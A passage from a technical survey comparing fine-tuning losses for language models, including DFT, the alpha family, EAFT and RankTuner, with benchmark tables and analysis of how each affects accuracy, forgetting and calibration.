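They tested this with three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. The search chose among whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens. One version scored them by perplexity, a measure based on the average NLL per token, and the other used a separate model trained to judge whether a step is correct. These are the success rates without any selection and with the widest beam, which compares up to 16 candidates at a time:

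| Model | Perplexity, no selection | Perplexity, beam of 4 | Step judge, no selection | Step judge, beam of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The model's own confidence was therefore a poor guide for the search, while the step judge helped all three models. This supports the idea that selection exploits errors in the model's probabilities. However, the drops for Llama and Mistral are uncertain, because their scores at the widest beam have standard errors of 3.4 and 2.7 points. Dalal and colleagues did not measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$, so the results are consistent with their formula but do not test it closely.

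Perplexity averages over tokens, so it has no built-in preference for short text. Without that preference, beam search lost at most 5.4 points, whereas Zhang and colleagues' 7B base model lost 26.6 points on GSM8K and 45.8 on MATH-500. The models, tests and search methods all differ, but the contrast suggests that selection among noisy scores explains only part of those larger losses.

*Unleashing the True Potential of LLMs* (2025) compares greedy decoding with beam search on GSM8K for six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. Beam search scored higher for five models and 1.8 points lower for the sixth. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 84.2% with greedy decoding and 85.1% with beam search. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the base version scored 77.0% with greedy decoding but only 51.5% with beam search. One possible reason for the difference is that instruction-tuned models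 have learned when to stop, though the two studies also used different prompts.

Beam search can still fail in much larger models. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight models with up to 235 billion parameters on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Wider beams left accuracy flat or reduced it, with sharp drops for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B at widths above 2. Many of these models had been trained with reinforcement learning, so the problem is not specific to SFT, and correcting the SFT loss may not be enough to prevent it.

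High probability can be a sign of a good response, even in a base model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that draws responses from a sharpened version of a base model's distribution, without any training. Its accuracy on reasoning problems matched and sometimes exceeded that of a model trained with reinforcement learning, so more probable solutions tended to be better, at least in those experiments. This is compatible with beam search failing on the few responses with the very highest scores, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that a base model's probabilities are too inflated to guide a search.

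The practical case for repairing beam search is also limited because developers can use the extra computation in other ways. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) includes token-level beam search as a standard baseline but describes it as weaker for step-by-step reasoning because it does not search over whole solutions. Another baseline samples eight complete solutions and takes the most common answer, which requires no change to the training loss.

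## Weighting tokens by the model's own probability

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's loss by the model's own probability for that token, so training concentrates on tokens that already have high probability. In mathematics, this one-line change raised a small model's average accuracy from 18.01% with SFT to 31.58%. But the weighted loss, unlike the NLL, is not proper. With unlimited data, it would make the model certain of the most common token in every context.

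### The inverse-probability reward

DFT comes from rewriting the SFT gradient in the terms of reinforcement learning. In a standard method called the policy gradient, the model samples responses $y$, and training moves its parameters in the direction

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward, so responses with high rewards become more probable. SFT raises the log-probability of one demonstration $y^*$, and Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, write its direction in the same form:

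$$\nabla \log \pi(y^*) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 for the demonstration and 0 for every other response, so only the demonstration's term remains in the sum, and its two probabilities cancel. SFT therefore looks like reinforcement learning with a reward of $1/\pi(y^*)$ for reproducing the demonstration exactly and zero for anything else. Wu and colleagues argue that this reward is badly designed because it becomes huge when the model gives the demonstration a low probability, which in their view causes unstable training and poor generalisation.

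The equation is exact, but the diagnosis is an interpretation. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.01, the implied reward is 100, but sampling would produce that token only about once in a hundred attempts. SFT doesn't sample from the model, so it has none of the variance that such rare, large rewards would cause. The update to the token's logit is proportional to $1 - p$, which never exceeds 1, however improbable the token. Wu and colleagues themselves describe the rewriting as purely a theoretical lens.

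The inverse probability that Wu and colleagues remove is also why the NLL favors calibrated probabilities. With unlimited data, the average reward for token $a$ is $q_a/p_a$, where $q_a$ is its true probability and $p_a$ is the model's. This reward is above 1 for tokens that the model underestimates and below 1 for tokens that it overestimates. Once the model matches the true distribution, the average reward is exactly 1 for every token and training no longer changes the model. Without the division by $p_a$, the average reward is $q_a$, and the model maximizes it by always choosing the most common token, as in the earlier example where always answering "yes" gives the highest reward.

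### Dynamic Fine-Tuning and the alpha family

DFT cancels the inverse probability by multiplying the loss by the probability. For a demonstration whose tokens have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{sg}(p_t) \log p_t$$

The stop-gradient $\text{sg}$ makes training treat the weight as a constant. The gradient for one token is then $p_t \times (-\nabla p_t / p_t) = -\nabla p_t$, the same as for the loss $1 - p_t$. DFT thus maximises the probability of each demonstrated token, whereas SFT maximises its logarithm. Without the stop-gradient, the loss would be $-p_t \log p_t$, which gets smaller as $p_t$ falls from about 0.37 towards zero, so training would make improbable demonstrated tokens even less probable.

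The derivation applies to whole responses, but DFT applies it to each token. Wu and colleagues also tried weighting each response by its total probability, which is tiny for any long solution (about 0.00004 for 200 tokens at 0.95 each). Average accuracy was then 15.75%, about the same as the untrained model's 15.92%. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) redoes the derivation for single tokens, where the reward after the correction is 1 for writing the demonstrated token. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) applies this by sampling several candidates for each token and rewarding those that match the demonstration. The method is equivalent to DFT if it does not penalise the other candidates.

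Pang and He proposed a similar weight five years earlier in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020). Their method, GOLD, also multiplies each token's update by the model's probability, along with an estimate of how good the next few tokens are. GOLD includes precautions that DFT omits. It starts from a model that has already had maximum-likelihood training, takes the weights from a copy of the model that it updates only periodically, and sets a small minimum weight so that the model can still learn tokens to which it assigns very low probability.

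The NLL and DFT are both members of a family of losses that Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compare systematically:

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes $-\log p$, the NLL. At $\alpha = 1$ it is $1 - p$, which has the same gradient as DFT. One step of training raises the demonstrated token's logit in proportion to $p^\alpha(1-p)$:

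| Probability of the demonstrated token | NLL | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ (DFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

The NLL gives the largest updates for tokens to which the model assigns low probability. DFT gives its largest updates for tokens with probability 0.5, and its update for a token with probability 0.01 is a hundredth the size of the NLL's. For a token with probability 0.99, the two updates are nearly the same.

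In a two-token context with free logits, DFT needs about 19 times as many small steps as the NLL to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5. It can therefore largely avoid fitting an isolated mistake in the data, which SFT might memorise. But DFT needs almost exactly as many steps as the NLL to raise the probability from 0.99 to 0.999, so it barely slows the growth of confidence in tokens that already have high probability.

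### Accuracy in familiar and unfamiliar domains

Wu and colleagues trained five base models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested them on five benchmarks, from the MATH-500 problems to olympiad questions. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
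| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

DFT scored higher than SFT at all four learning rates tested on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so a badly chosen rate for SFT doesn't explain the gap. The gap narrowed when the same model was trained on better demonstrations, which were verified solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. With these, SFT reached 29.16% and DFT 38.19%.

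DFT failed when the model had to learn facts. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that Wikipedia can answer, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. The model assigns low probability to the tokens of a fact it doesn't know, so DFT gives them almost no weight.

Li and colleagues turn this contrast into a general claim, based on 8 models and 27 benchmarks in 7 domains. They place tasks on a "model-capability continuum" according to how well pre-training prepared the model for them. Their measure is the average probability that the base model gives to the tokens of the training demonstrations. It was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 to 0.6 for medicine, and between 0.01 and 0.07 for puzzles in which the model has to read a word drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. The table shows average accuracy, or exact matches for the puzzles:

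| Task | Model | Before training | NLL | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Seven low-resource languages | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| Seven low-resource languages | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 16.2 | 13.3 |
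| Puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The advantage of $\alpha = 1$ is large in mathematics, disappears in medicine and reverses in the other two domains. On the puzzles, training with $\alpha = 1$ lowered the similarity between Qwen2.5-7B's answers and the right ones from 44.9 to 10.2 on a 100-point scale, while training with the NLL raised it to 82.5. The drop may have occurred because a model that cannot yet read the puzzles gets the lowest loss under $\alpha = 1$ by always writing the most common characters.

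The harm to SFT in mathematics seems to come from low-probability tokens. Ignoring tokens with a probability below 0.2 and using the ordinary NLL for the rest gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B an average of 38.2%, slightly better than $\alpha = 1$. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Li and colleagues traced most of the damage to the least probable 10% of tokens, and training on only the most probable 10% gave the best results.

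Part of the benefit may come from resistance to bad labels. On a multiple-choice science test with clean labels, Qwen2.5-14B scored 95.0% with the NLL and 93.4% with $\alpha = 1$. After Li and colleagues corrupted some of the labels, the NLL model fell to 27.0%, which is close to guessing among four options, while the $\alpha = 1$ model fell only to 91.6%. They describe the added noise as small, but a little random noise shouldn't cause such a large drop, because the right answer would still be the most common label. The drop probably reflects an unusual training run or an unusual kind of noise more than a general weakness of the NLL.

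Larger models also benefited more. On general instructions, a judge preferred the $\alpha = 1$ version of Qwen2.5 to the NLL version in 41.0% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. The largest model was also trained with a learning rate 50 times lower than the smallest, so size may not be the only reason. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives some outside support for the general pattern. In its controlled test with synthetic data, DFT coped better than SFT when the data were too difficult for the size of the dataset, but had limited capacity to fit very complex data.

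### Sharper probabilities and sampling temperature

Both studies tested mathematics by sampling 16 answers to each problem at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's distribution unmodified. Losses with $\alpha$ above zero sharpen that distribution, and a model with a sharper distribution makes fewer random mistakes when sampled this way, even if it has learned no more mathematics.

To see why, take one context with unlimited data. The loss is the average of $(1 - p_a^\alpha)/\alpha$ over the true distribution $q$, and the probabilities must add up to 1. For $\alpha$ below 1, the minimum is where $q_a p_a^{\alpha - 1}$ is equal for all tokens, which gives

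$$p_a \propto q_a^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

This is the true distribution with its logits divided by a temperature of $1 - \alpha$. In the running example, A, B and C have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and setting $\alpha = 0.5$ squares these probabilities and rescales them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At $\alpha = 1$, as in DFT, the average loss is $1 - \sum_a q_a p_a$, which is lowest when A has a probability of 1. DFT therefore trains the model to sample the token that greedy decoding would pick.

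If there is a 1% chance of a slip at each of 200 tokens, as in the earlier example, and any slip makes the solution wrong, a calibrated model would get 13% of its sampled solutions right. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the chance of a slip at each token would fall to 0.01% and the success rate would rise to 98%. With greedy decoding, both models would solve the problem every time. A developer could get the same improvement from the calibrated model just by lowering the temperature.

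A fair comparison would therefore use greedy decoding, or give the SFT model its own best temperature. Neither study reports this for mathematics. Li and colleagues did use a temperature of 0 for medicine and for the puzzles, the two main domains where the advantage of $\alpha = 1$ disappeared or reversed, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between domains comes from pre-training and how much from decoding. Their theorem predicts that $1 - p$ initially learns faster than the NLL for strong models, but its measure of success also depends on sampling. It is the chance that a token sampled from the model matches one from the true distribution, which rewards overconfidence. In the running example, the calibrated model would score 0.38 and a model that is certain of A would score 0.5.

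Some evidence suggests that sharpening doesn't fully explain the results. DFT raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on the coding benchmark HumanEval from 62.2% to 67.7%, while SFT lowered it to 54.9%. Researchers usually run this benchmark with greedy decoding, though Wu and colleagues do not specify the temperature they used. Temperature alone also can't explain the puzzle results, since the NLL model solved 35% of the puzzles with greedy decoding and the other model solved none.

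However, reinforcement learning, which also sharpens the distribution, removes most of DFT's lead over SFT in mathematics. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after each kind of fine-tuning. The SFT model then reached 31.54% and the DFT model 33.57%, so DFT's lead fell from 13.6 points to 2.0. This would be expected if much of the lead came from sharper probabilities, though reinforcement learning may also have taught the SFT model what it had missed.

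### Effects on calibration

The losses with $\alpha$ above zero are not proper. With unlimited data, a token that comes next 80% of the time would get a probability of 0.94 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1 at $\alpha = 1$. When $\alpha$ is above 1, training can also settle on whichever token the model already favours, even if another is more common. Li and colleagues tested values up to 10, and accuracy in mathematics stayed about as high as at $\alpha = 1$. A loss that ignores tokens with a probability below 0.2 is not proper either. If C's probability drops below that threshold, demonstrations of C no longer raise it, while demonstrations of A and B keep lowering it.

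Wu and colleagues suggest that DFT improves calibration, but they report no measurement of it. Their analysis of token probabilities on the training set suggests the opposite. SFT raised the probabilities of the demonstrated tokens fairly uniformly, mainly by lifting the lowest ones. DFT moved some close to 1 and others close to 0. The tokens with probabilities close to 0 were mostly punctuation marks and words such as "the" and "let", which occur where a writer has several good options. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one option will give a very low probability to demonstrations that use another, as the population optimum at $\alpha = 1$ predicts.

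Wu and colleagues see this as a benefit because training need not focus on words that carry little meaning. They may be right about accuracy. But when the model puts nearly all its probability on "so" and the writer chose "then", that probability no longer reflects how often "so" comes next.

Sharpening might still bring confidence in whole answers closer to accuracy for underconfident models, such as base models that write out their reasoning. However, it would sharpen just as much on questions where the most common answer is wrong, and nothing in the loss would stop the sharpening once confidence matched accuracy.

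Focal loss, which computer-vision researchers introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images, weights tokens in the opposite way:

$$f(p) = -(1-p)^\gamma \log p$$

The focal loss factor $(1-p)^\gamma$ reduces the loss on tokens the model already predicts well. With $\gamma = 2$, the logit update for a token with probability 0.01 is 1.06, slightly more than under the NLL, while the update for a token with probability 0.99 is about 0.000003, over 3,000 times smaller than under the NLL. Focal loss therefore almost stops the logit growth that makes a model overconfident when it memorises its demonstrations. Wu and colleagues argue that language models need the reverse weighting, because the main problem is now overfitting rather than underfitting. This may be right for noisy demonstrations, but overfitting also makes models overconfident, and focal loss's weighting helps more with that.

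Focal loss is not proper either. With $\gamma = 2$ and unlimited data, a model would give A, B and C probabilities of about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.25, and would give only 0.69 to a token that comes next 90% of the time (with one alternative). This underconfidence can improve the calibration of an overconfident model, but the two errors cancel only if $\gamma$ happens to suit the model and the amount of training.

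### Weights from the source of the demonstrations

DFT's weight depends only on the model being trained. In other methods, the weights also depend on where the demonstrations came from. Importance-weighted SFT (Qin and Springenberg, 2025), for example, uses a separate reference model to calculate its weights. Wu and colleagues compared the two methods in mathematics on five models. DFT was more accurate for four of them, but importance-weighted SFT was more accurate for the strongest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (39.60% against 37.15%).

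PEAR, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, introduce, prepares a model for later reinforcement learning. It compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with the model that wrote the demonstrations, $\pi_\beta$. In the main version, the weight of token $t$ is

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

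where $\gamma$, here 0.999, slightly reduces the weights of early tokens. The product covers the tokens after $t$, not $t$ itself. If the model in training would be unlikely to continue as the demonstration does, learning to write token $t$ is of little use to it, because it would then go somewhere else. In the experiments, each ratio had to stay between 0.92 and 1.35, so a weight could become small only if many later tokens were implausible.

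Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 100,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-8B and then applied GRPO. They also tried weighting each token by its own ratio alone. These are the average accuracies on mathematics benchmarks after both stages:

| Model size | SFT, then GRPO | Token's own ratio, then GRPO | PEAR, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| 1.7B | 23 | 18 | 26 |
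| 4B | 39 | 38 | 44 |
| 8B | 36 | 30 | 41 |

PEAR also beat DFT after reinforcement learning, although it was sometimes no better than SFT before reinforcement learning. On logic puzzles, by contrast, several alpha-family losses and similar methods often lost some or all of their advantage over SFT after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-1.7B, the NLL restricted to high-probability tokens was the best loss before reinforcement learning and the worst after it. One plausible reason is that a model with a very sharp distribution generates fewer different solutions, so reinforcement learning has less to select from.

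PEAR isn't designed to produce calibrated confidence. A simpler version multiplies the ratios over the whole response. If all the demonstrations are correct solutions from $\pi_\beta$, the average SFT update then becomes the policy gradient for correctness, apart from the limits on the weights. That gradient rewards certainty rather than calibration.

### Weighting whole demonstrations

Two refinements from 2026 adjust the weight of an entire demonstration. Zhou and colleagues combine DFT with a second weight that depends on the demonstration's average NLL per token. A demonstration whose NLL is at or below its batch's average keeps its full weight, while one a standard deviation above the average gets a weight of 0.37. Their method can also replace demonstrations that remain improbable with the model's own responses.

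Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy in mathematics rose from 11.02% with DFT to 12.73%. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Zhou and colleagues report an average of 33.42%, up from 31.58%, but the five scores in the same row average 36.68%, so the size of the gain is unclear. Like DFT's weight, the second weight reduces the influence of anything to which the model assigns low probability. Replacing demonstrations with the model's own output goes further, because the model then trains on what it already predicts, without any check that it is right.

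*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) weights each demonstration according to whether the model can currently solve the problem, which none of the other weights here take into account. Before each update, the model attempts the question twice, and the ordinary SFT loss on the demonstration is multiplied by 1 minus the share of correct attempts, giving a weight of 1, 0.5 or 0. Unlike DFT, this method concentrates on problems the model cannot yet solve.

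They trained three Qwen3 base models on 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics questions. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 56.4% on MATH-500 before training, 52.2% after SFT and 57.4% after training with the new token weights. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the scores were 25.8%, 17.2% and 26.3%. On these two tests, the new weights helped this model mainly by avoiding the damage that SFT did.

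In theory, this weight is also better for calibration because it keeps the true distribution as the population optimum. It depends on the question but not on which response the expert gave, so every demonstration for a question counts equally. DFT's weight shifts the optimum because it depends on the demonstrated token. The new weight also stops training on questions the model answers reliably, where more training would mostly raise its confidence. But each remaining demonstration still has a one-hot target, and most of these demonstrations are for questions the model gets wrong. If the dataset is small enough to memorise, the model could become most confident on the kind of question where it is least reliable.

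## Weighting tokens by the model's uncertainty

A model can give a demonstrated token low probability because it is unsure what comes next or because it is confident in a different token. DFT gives the token little weight in both cases. Three methods from early 2026 use the spread of the whole next-token distribution to distinguish the two cases, but they differ in how they treat the second. None of the three studies measures calibration error. The simplest method keeps the population optimum of the NLL, but it hardly corrects a model that is already overconfident.

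### Unsure, or sure of something else

The demonstrated token can have a probability of 0.05 in two contexts with very different entropies. In the first, twenty tokens have a probability of 0.05 each, so the entropy is 3.00. In the second, one other token has the remaining 0.95, so the entropy is only 0.20. In both contexts, SFT raises the demonstrated token's logit by 0.95 times the learning rate, and DFT raises it by 0.048 times the learning rate.

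In the first context, SFT lowers the logits of the nineteen other tokens by 0.05 each. In the second, it lowers the rival's logit by 0.95, which changes a firm prediction. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls a demonstrated token a "confident conflict" if both its probability and the entropy of the model's prediction are low. The paper argues that fitting such tokens overwrites general knowledge and makes the model forget skills it had before SFT. In its example, the model would write "ball" where the demonstration has "truncated icosahedron". Both could be correct, so a conflict doesn't necessarily mean that the model or the demonstration is wrong.

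Diao and colleagues found a large cluster of confident conflicts in SFT data but not in text that the model had generated itself. This difference is almost inevitable, because a model that gives one token a very high probability rarely samples another. In a more informative pilot experiment, they masked the loss for tokens in the bottom 15% of both entropy and probability, which nearly eliminated the forgetting. They conclude that confident conflicts are its main cause, but they do not report masking the same number of other tokens, which would show how much the choice of tokens matters.

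### Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning

Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT) replaces the mask with a gradual weight, or gate:

$$L_{\text{EAFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde{H}_t \log p_t, \qquad \tilde{H}_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{top-20}}}{3.0}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the demonstrated token and $H_t^{\text{top-20}}$ is the entropy over the twenty most probable tokens. Dividing by 3.0, roughly the logarithm of 20, keeps the gate between 0 and 1. Using only twenty tokens saves memory, and the result correlates with the full entropy at 0.999. In the two example contexts, the gate values are 1.00 and 0.07.

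Diao and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models for ten epochs on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions written by a much larger model. The mathematics score is the average of results on GSM8K and two years of the AIME competition. The general score is the average of results on MMLU, IFEval (a test of following instructions) and CLUEWSC (a Chinese test of identifying what pronouns refer to).

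| Model | Score | Before training | SFT | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | General | 81.1 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | Mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| GLM4-9B | General | 76.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 |

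EAFT came within about one point of SFT in mathematics and lost less general ability with all three models. It also reduced forgetting after training on medical questions and software tool use.

The Qwen3-4B results are limited evidence for EAFT. SFT improved the model's mathematics score by only 1.1 points, the equivalent of solving one more AIME problem. Most of the forgetting occurred on CLUEWSC, where the score fell from 85.2 to 74.5 with SFT and to 83.7 with EAFT. On the other two general tests, EAFT was at most 0.6 points better than SFT. Qwen2.5-32B provides stronger evidence, because it gained more than 20 points in mathematics and EAFT still beat SFT by 2.1 points on MMLU and 4.2 on IFEval.

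A hard mask on the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy also prevented forgetting in Qwen3-4B, but it reduced the mathematics score to 65.6, below the score before training. Diao and colleagues infer that confident conflicts contain information the model needs. This is plausible, because masking a low-entropy token that the model already predicts correctly removes almost no gradient.

### What the gate does to confidence

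The effect on calibration depends on whether training treats the gate as a constant. If the gate were not held constant, the model could reduce its loss by becoming more certain of the wrong token. In the second example context, lowering the demonstrated token's probability from 0.05 to 0.01 would reduce the weighted loss from 0.20 to 0.09, because the entropy falls proportionally more than the NLL rises.

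The published formula does not specify whether gradients pass through the gate. The implementation that ymxyll (2026), in *[feature] add support for EAFT loss*, proposed for the training library ms-swift calculates the gate from detached logits, so no gradient passes through it. The method's official repository, PRIS-CV's *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), links to the same developer's code.

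A constant gate depends on the context but not on which token the expert wrote. With unlimited data, the average step on the logit of token $a$ is therefore proportional to

$$\tilde{H}\,(q_a - p_a)$$

where $q_a$ is the true probability. The step is zero when the model matches the true distribution, as with the NLL. In the running example, the population optimum for A, B and C stays at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

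But the gate changes how fast the model gets there. If the model starts at (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the entropy is 0.11 and the gate is about 0.04, so EAFT corrects the overconfidence 27 times more slowly than SFT. If A starts at 0.999 and the other two share the rest equally, the correction is about 350 times slower.

The gate also makes a model's confidence grow more slowly when it memorises a single demonstration. In a two-token context with free logits, EAFT needs over 200 times as many small steps as SFT to raise a probability from 0.99 to 0.999. In Diao and colleagues' experiments, SFT drove the loss on low-entropy tokens towards zero, while EAFT kept it stable.

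EAFT therefore nearly freezes confidence wherever it is already high. This is useful for a well-calibrated base model that will be trained for many passes over a small dataset. But if a model starts out overconfident, like the Qwen3 models whose ECE fell sharply after SFT, EAFT would slow that correction.

### Protecting knowledge and protecting errors

Suppose a demonstration correctly gives "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, but the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.98. EAFT assigns this token a weight of about 0.04. It would assign the same weight if the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.98 and the demonstration mistakenly gave "Sydney". Because entropy measures only the model's confidence, the low weight protects the model's error in the first case as much as it protects the model's correct answer in the second.

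Which case is more common depends on the model's calibration. For example, a model might give its favourite token a probability of 0.98 in each of 100 contexts. If the model is calibrated, about two demonstrations will contradict it, and ignoring them does little harm. If 20 contradict it, the 18 extra conflicts are evidence that the model is overconfident, but the gate makes it learn very slowly from them.

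Diao and colleagues acknowledge that EAFT can protect confident errors, and they advise against using it to correct outdated facts. But they also count it as an advantage that the gate reacts when a model becomes overconfident about a falsehood during training. This helps when the demonstrations contain the falsehood, because training stops reinforcing it, but it preserves the falsehood when the demonstrations contradict it.

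Even plain SFT does not always change a model's answers. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned training examples into multiple-choice questions and tested models on them after SFT. Across ten datasets, the models consistently failed to pick the demonstrated answer for 15.3% of examples on average. The paper identifies conflict with pre-training knowledge as one of five causes. It did not test EAFT, which would probably leave more of these conflicts unresolved than plain SFT does.

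### RankTuner

RankTuner gives extra weight to the confident conflicts that EAFT suppresses. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, argue that a low probability matters most where the model should have found the token easy to predict. ("Calibration" in their title means adjusting one signal by the other, not matching confidence to accuracy.)

The method compares the demonstrated token's rank, $R$, when all tokens are sorted by probability, with the expected rank, the average rank of a token sampled from the model. In the context with a dominant rival, the demonstrated token ranks second and the expected rank is 1.05, so the model did worse than expected. With twenty equally likely tokens, the expected rank is 10.5, so failing to predict the demonstrated token is unsurprising.

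In practice, Yu and colleagues use the probability $p$ and the entropy in place of the ranks. At least $R$ tokens have a probability of $p$ or more, and these add up to at most 1, so $R$ cannot exceed $1/p$. The entropy gives a lower bound $s$ on the expected rank. The weight is

$$S = (p \cdot s)^{-K}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{\left[\log_2(1 + \max(R, s))\right]^2}$$

If the entropy $H$ is at least 2 bits, $s$ is $2^H/4 + 1$. Otherwise, $s$ is 2 minus the highest probability in the distribution. The confident conflict gets a weight $S$ of 3.2, while the token among twenty equally likely ones gets 1.1. For mathematics, Yu and colleagues multiply $S$ by $p$, as in DFT, which changes the weights to 0.16 and 0.05.

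They trained on 10,000 mathematics solutions and sampled 16 answers to each test problem at a temperature of 1.0. One of their baselines, token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), raises $p$ to a power that depends on the typical loss in each batch. The table shows the average over five benchmarks of how often a single answer was right, and how often at least one of the 16 was:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, any of 16 | Qwen3-8B, single | Qwen3-8B, any of 16 |
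|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 | 57.3 | 33.1 | 57.7 |
| SFT | 23.4 | 57.2 | 25.1 | 56.0 |
| EAFT | 24.0 | 55.7 | 26.2 | 59.9 |
| DFT | 34.6 | 53.8 | 38.6 | 56.7 |
| TALR | 37.5 | 59.9 | 39.2 | 63.4 |
| RankTuner | 37.3 | 63.3 | 40.7 | 66.3 |

RankTuner's clearest advantage is a higher chance that at least one of 16 answers is right. On single-answer accuracy, TALR roughly matched RankTuner with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and beat it with the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. DFT more than doubled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-answer accuracy but made the model less likely than before training to solve a problem in 16 attempts, as excessive sharpening would.

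The ranking of the methods depends on the starting model. In Diao and colleagues' test, TALR lowered Qwen3-4B's mathematics score from 68.3 to 64.4 and caused slightly more forgetting than SFT.

In one control, Yu and colleagues fixed $K$ at 1. This cancels the extra factor of $p$ in the mathematics version and leaves a weight of $1/s$, which depends only on the context. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then averaged 23.7% on single answers, almost the same as with SFT. EAFT, which favours uncertain contexts instead of confident ones, scored 24.0%. Weights that did not depend on the demonstrated token therefore barely changed accuracy. The large gains came only when the weight also increased with the token's own probability, which moves the population optimum away from the true distribution.

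Yu and colleagues also tested whether each signal picks out noise. They inserted an irrelevant sentence into 10% of 1,000 mathematics solutions and ranked all tokens by importance. Ranking by entropy put 55% of the inserted tokens in the top tenth, compared with 40% for low probability and 26% for RankTuner's signal. This suggests a weakness of EAFT, which gives high weights to noise where the model is unsure. The result is less relevant to DFT, which gives low-probability tokens less weight.

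For code, Yu and colleagues leave out the extra factor of $p$. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B then scored 62.7% on HumanEval, compared with 62.0% after SFT and 57.4% after DFT. Wu and colleagues had found DFT well ahead of SFT with the same model and benchmark, so DFT's advantage seems to depend on the training data or the test method. With Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, RankTuner scored 41.8%, slightly above SFT but well below the 51.3% the model scored before training.

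### Dynamic Entropy Fine-Tuning

Dynamic Entropy Fine-Tuning (DEFT) adjusts the exponent of the alpha family to each context. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, multiply the NLL gradient by

$$p^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \sum_v p(v)^2$$

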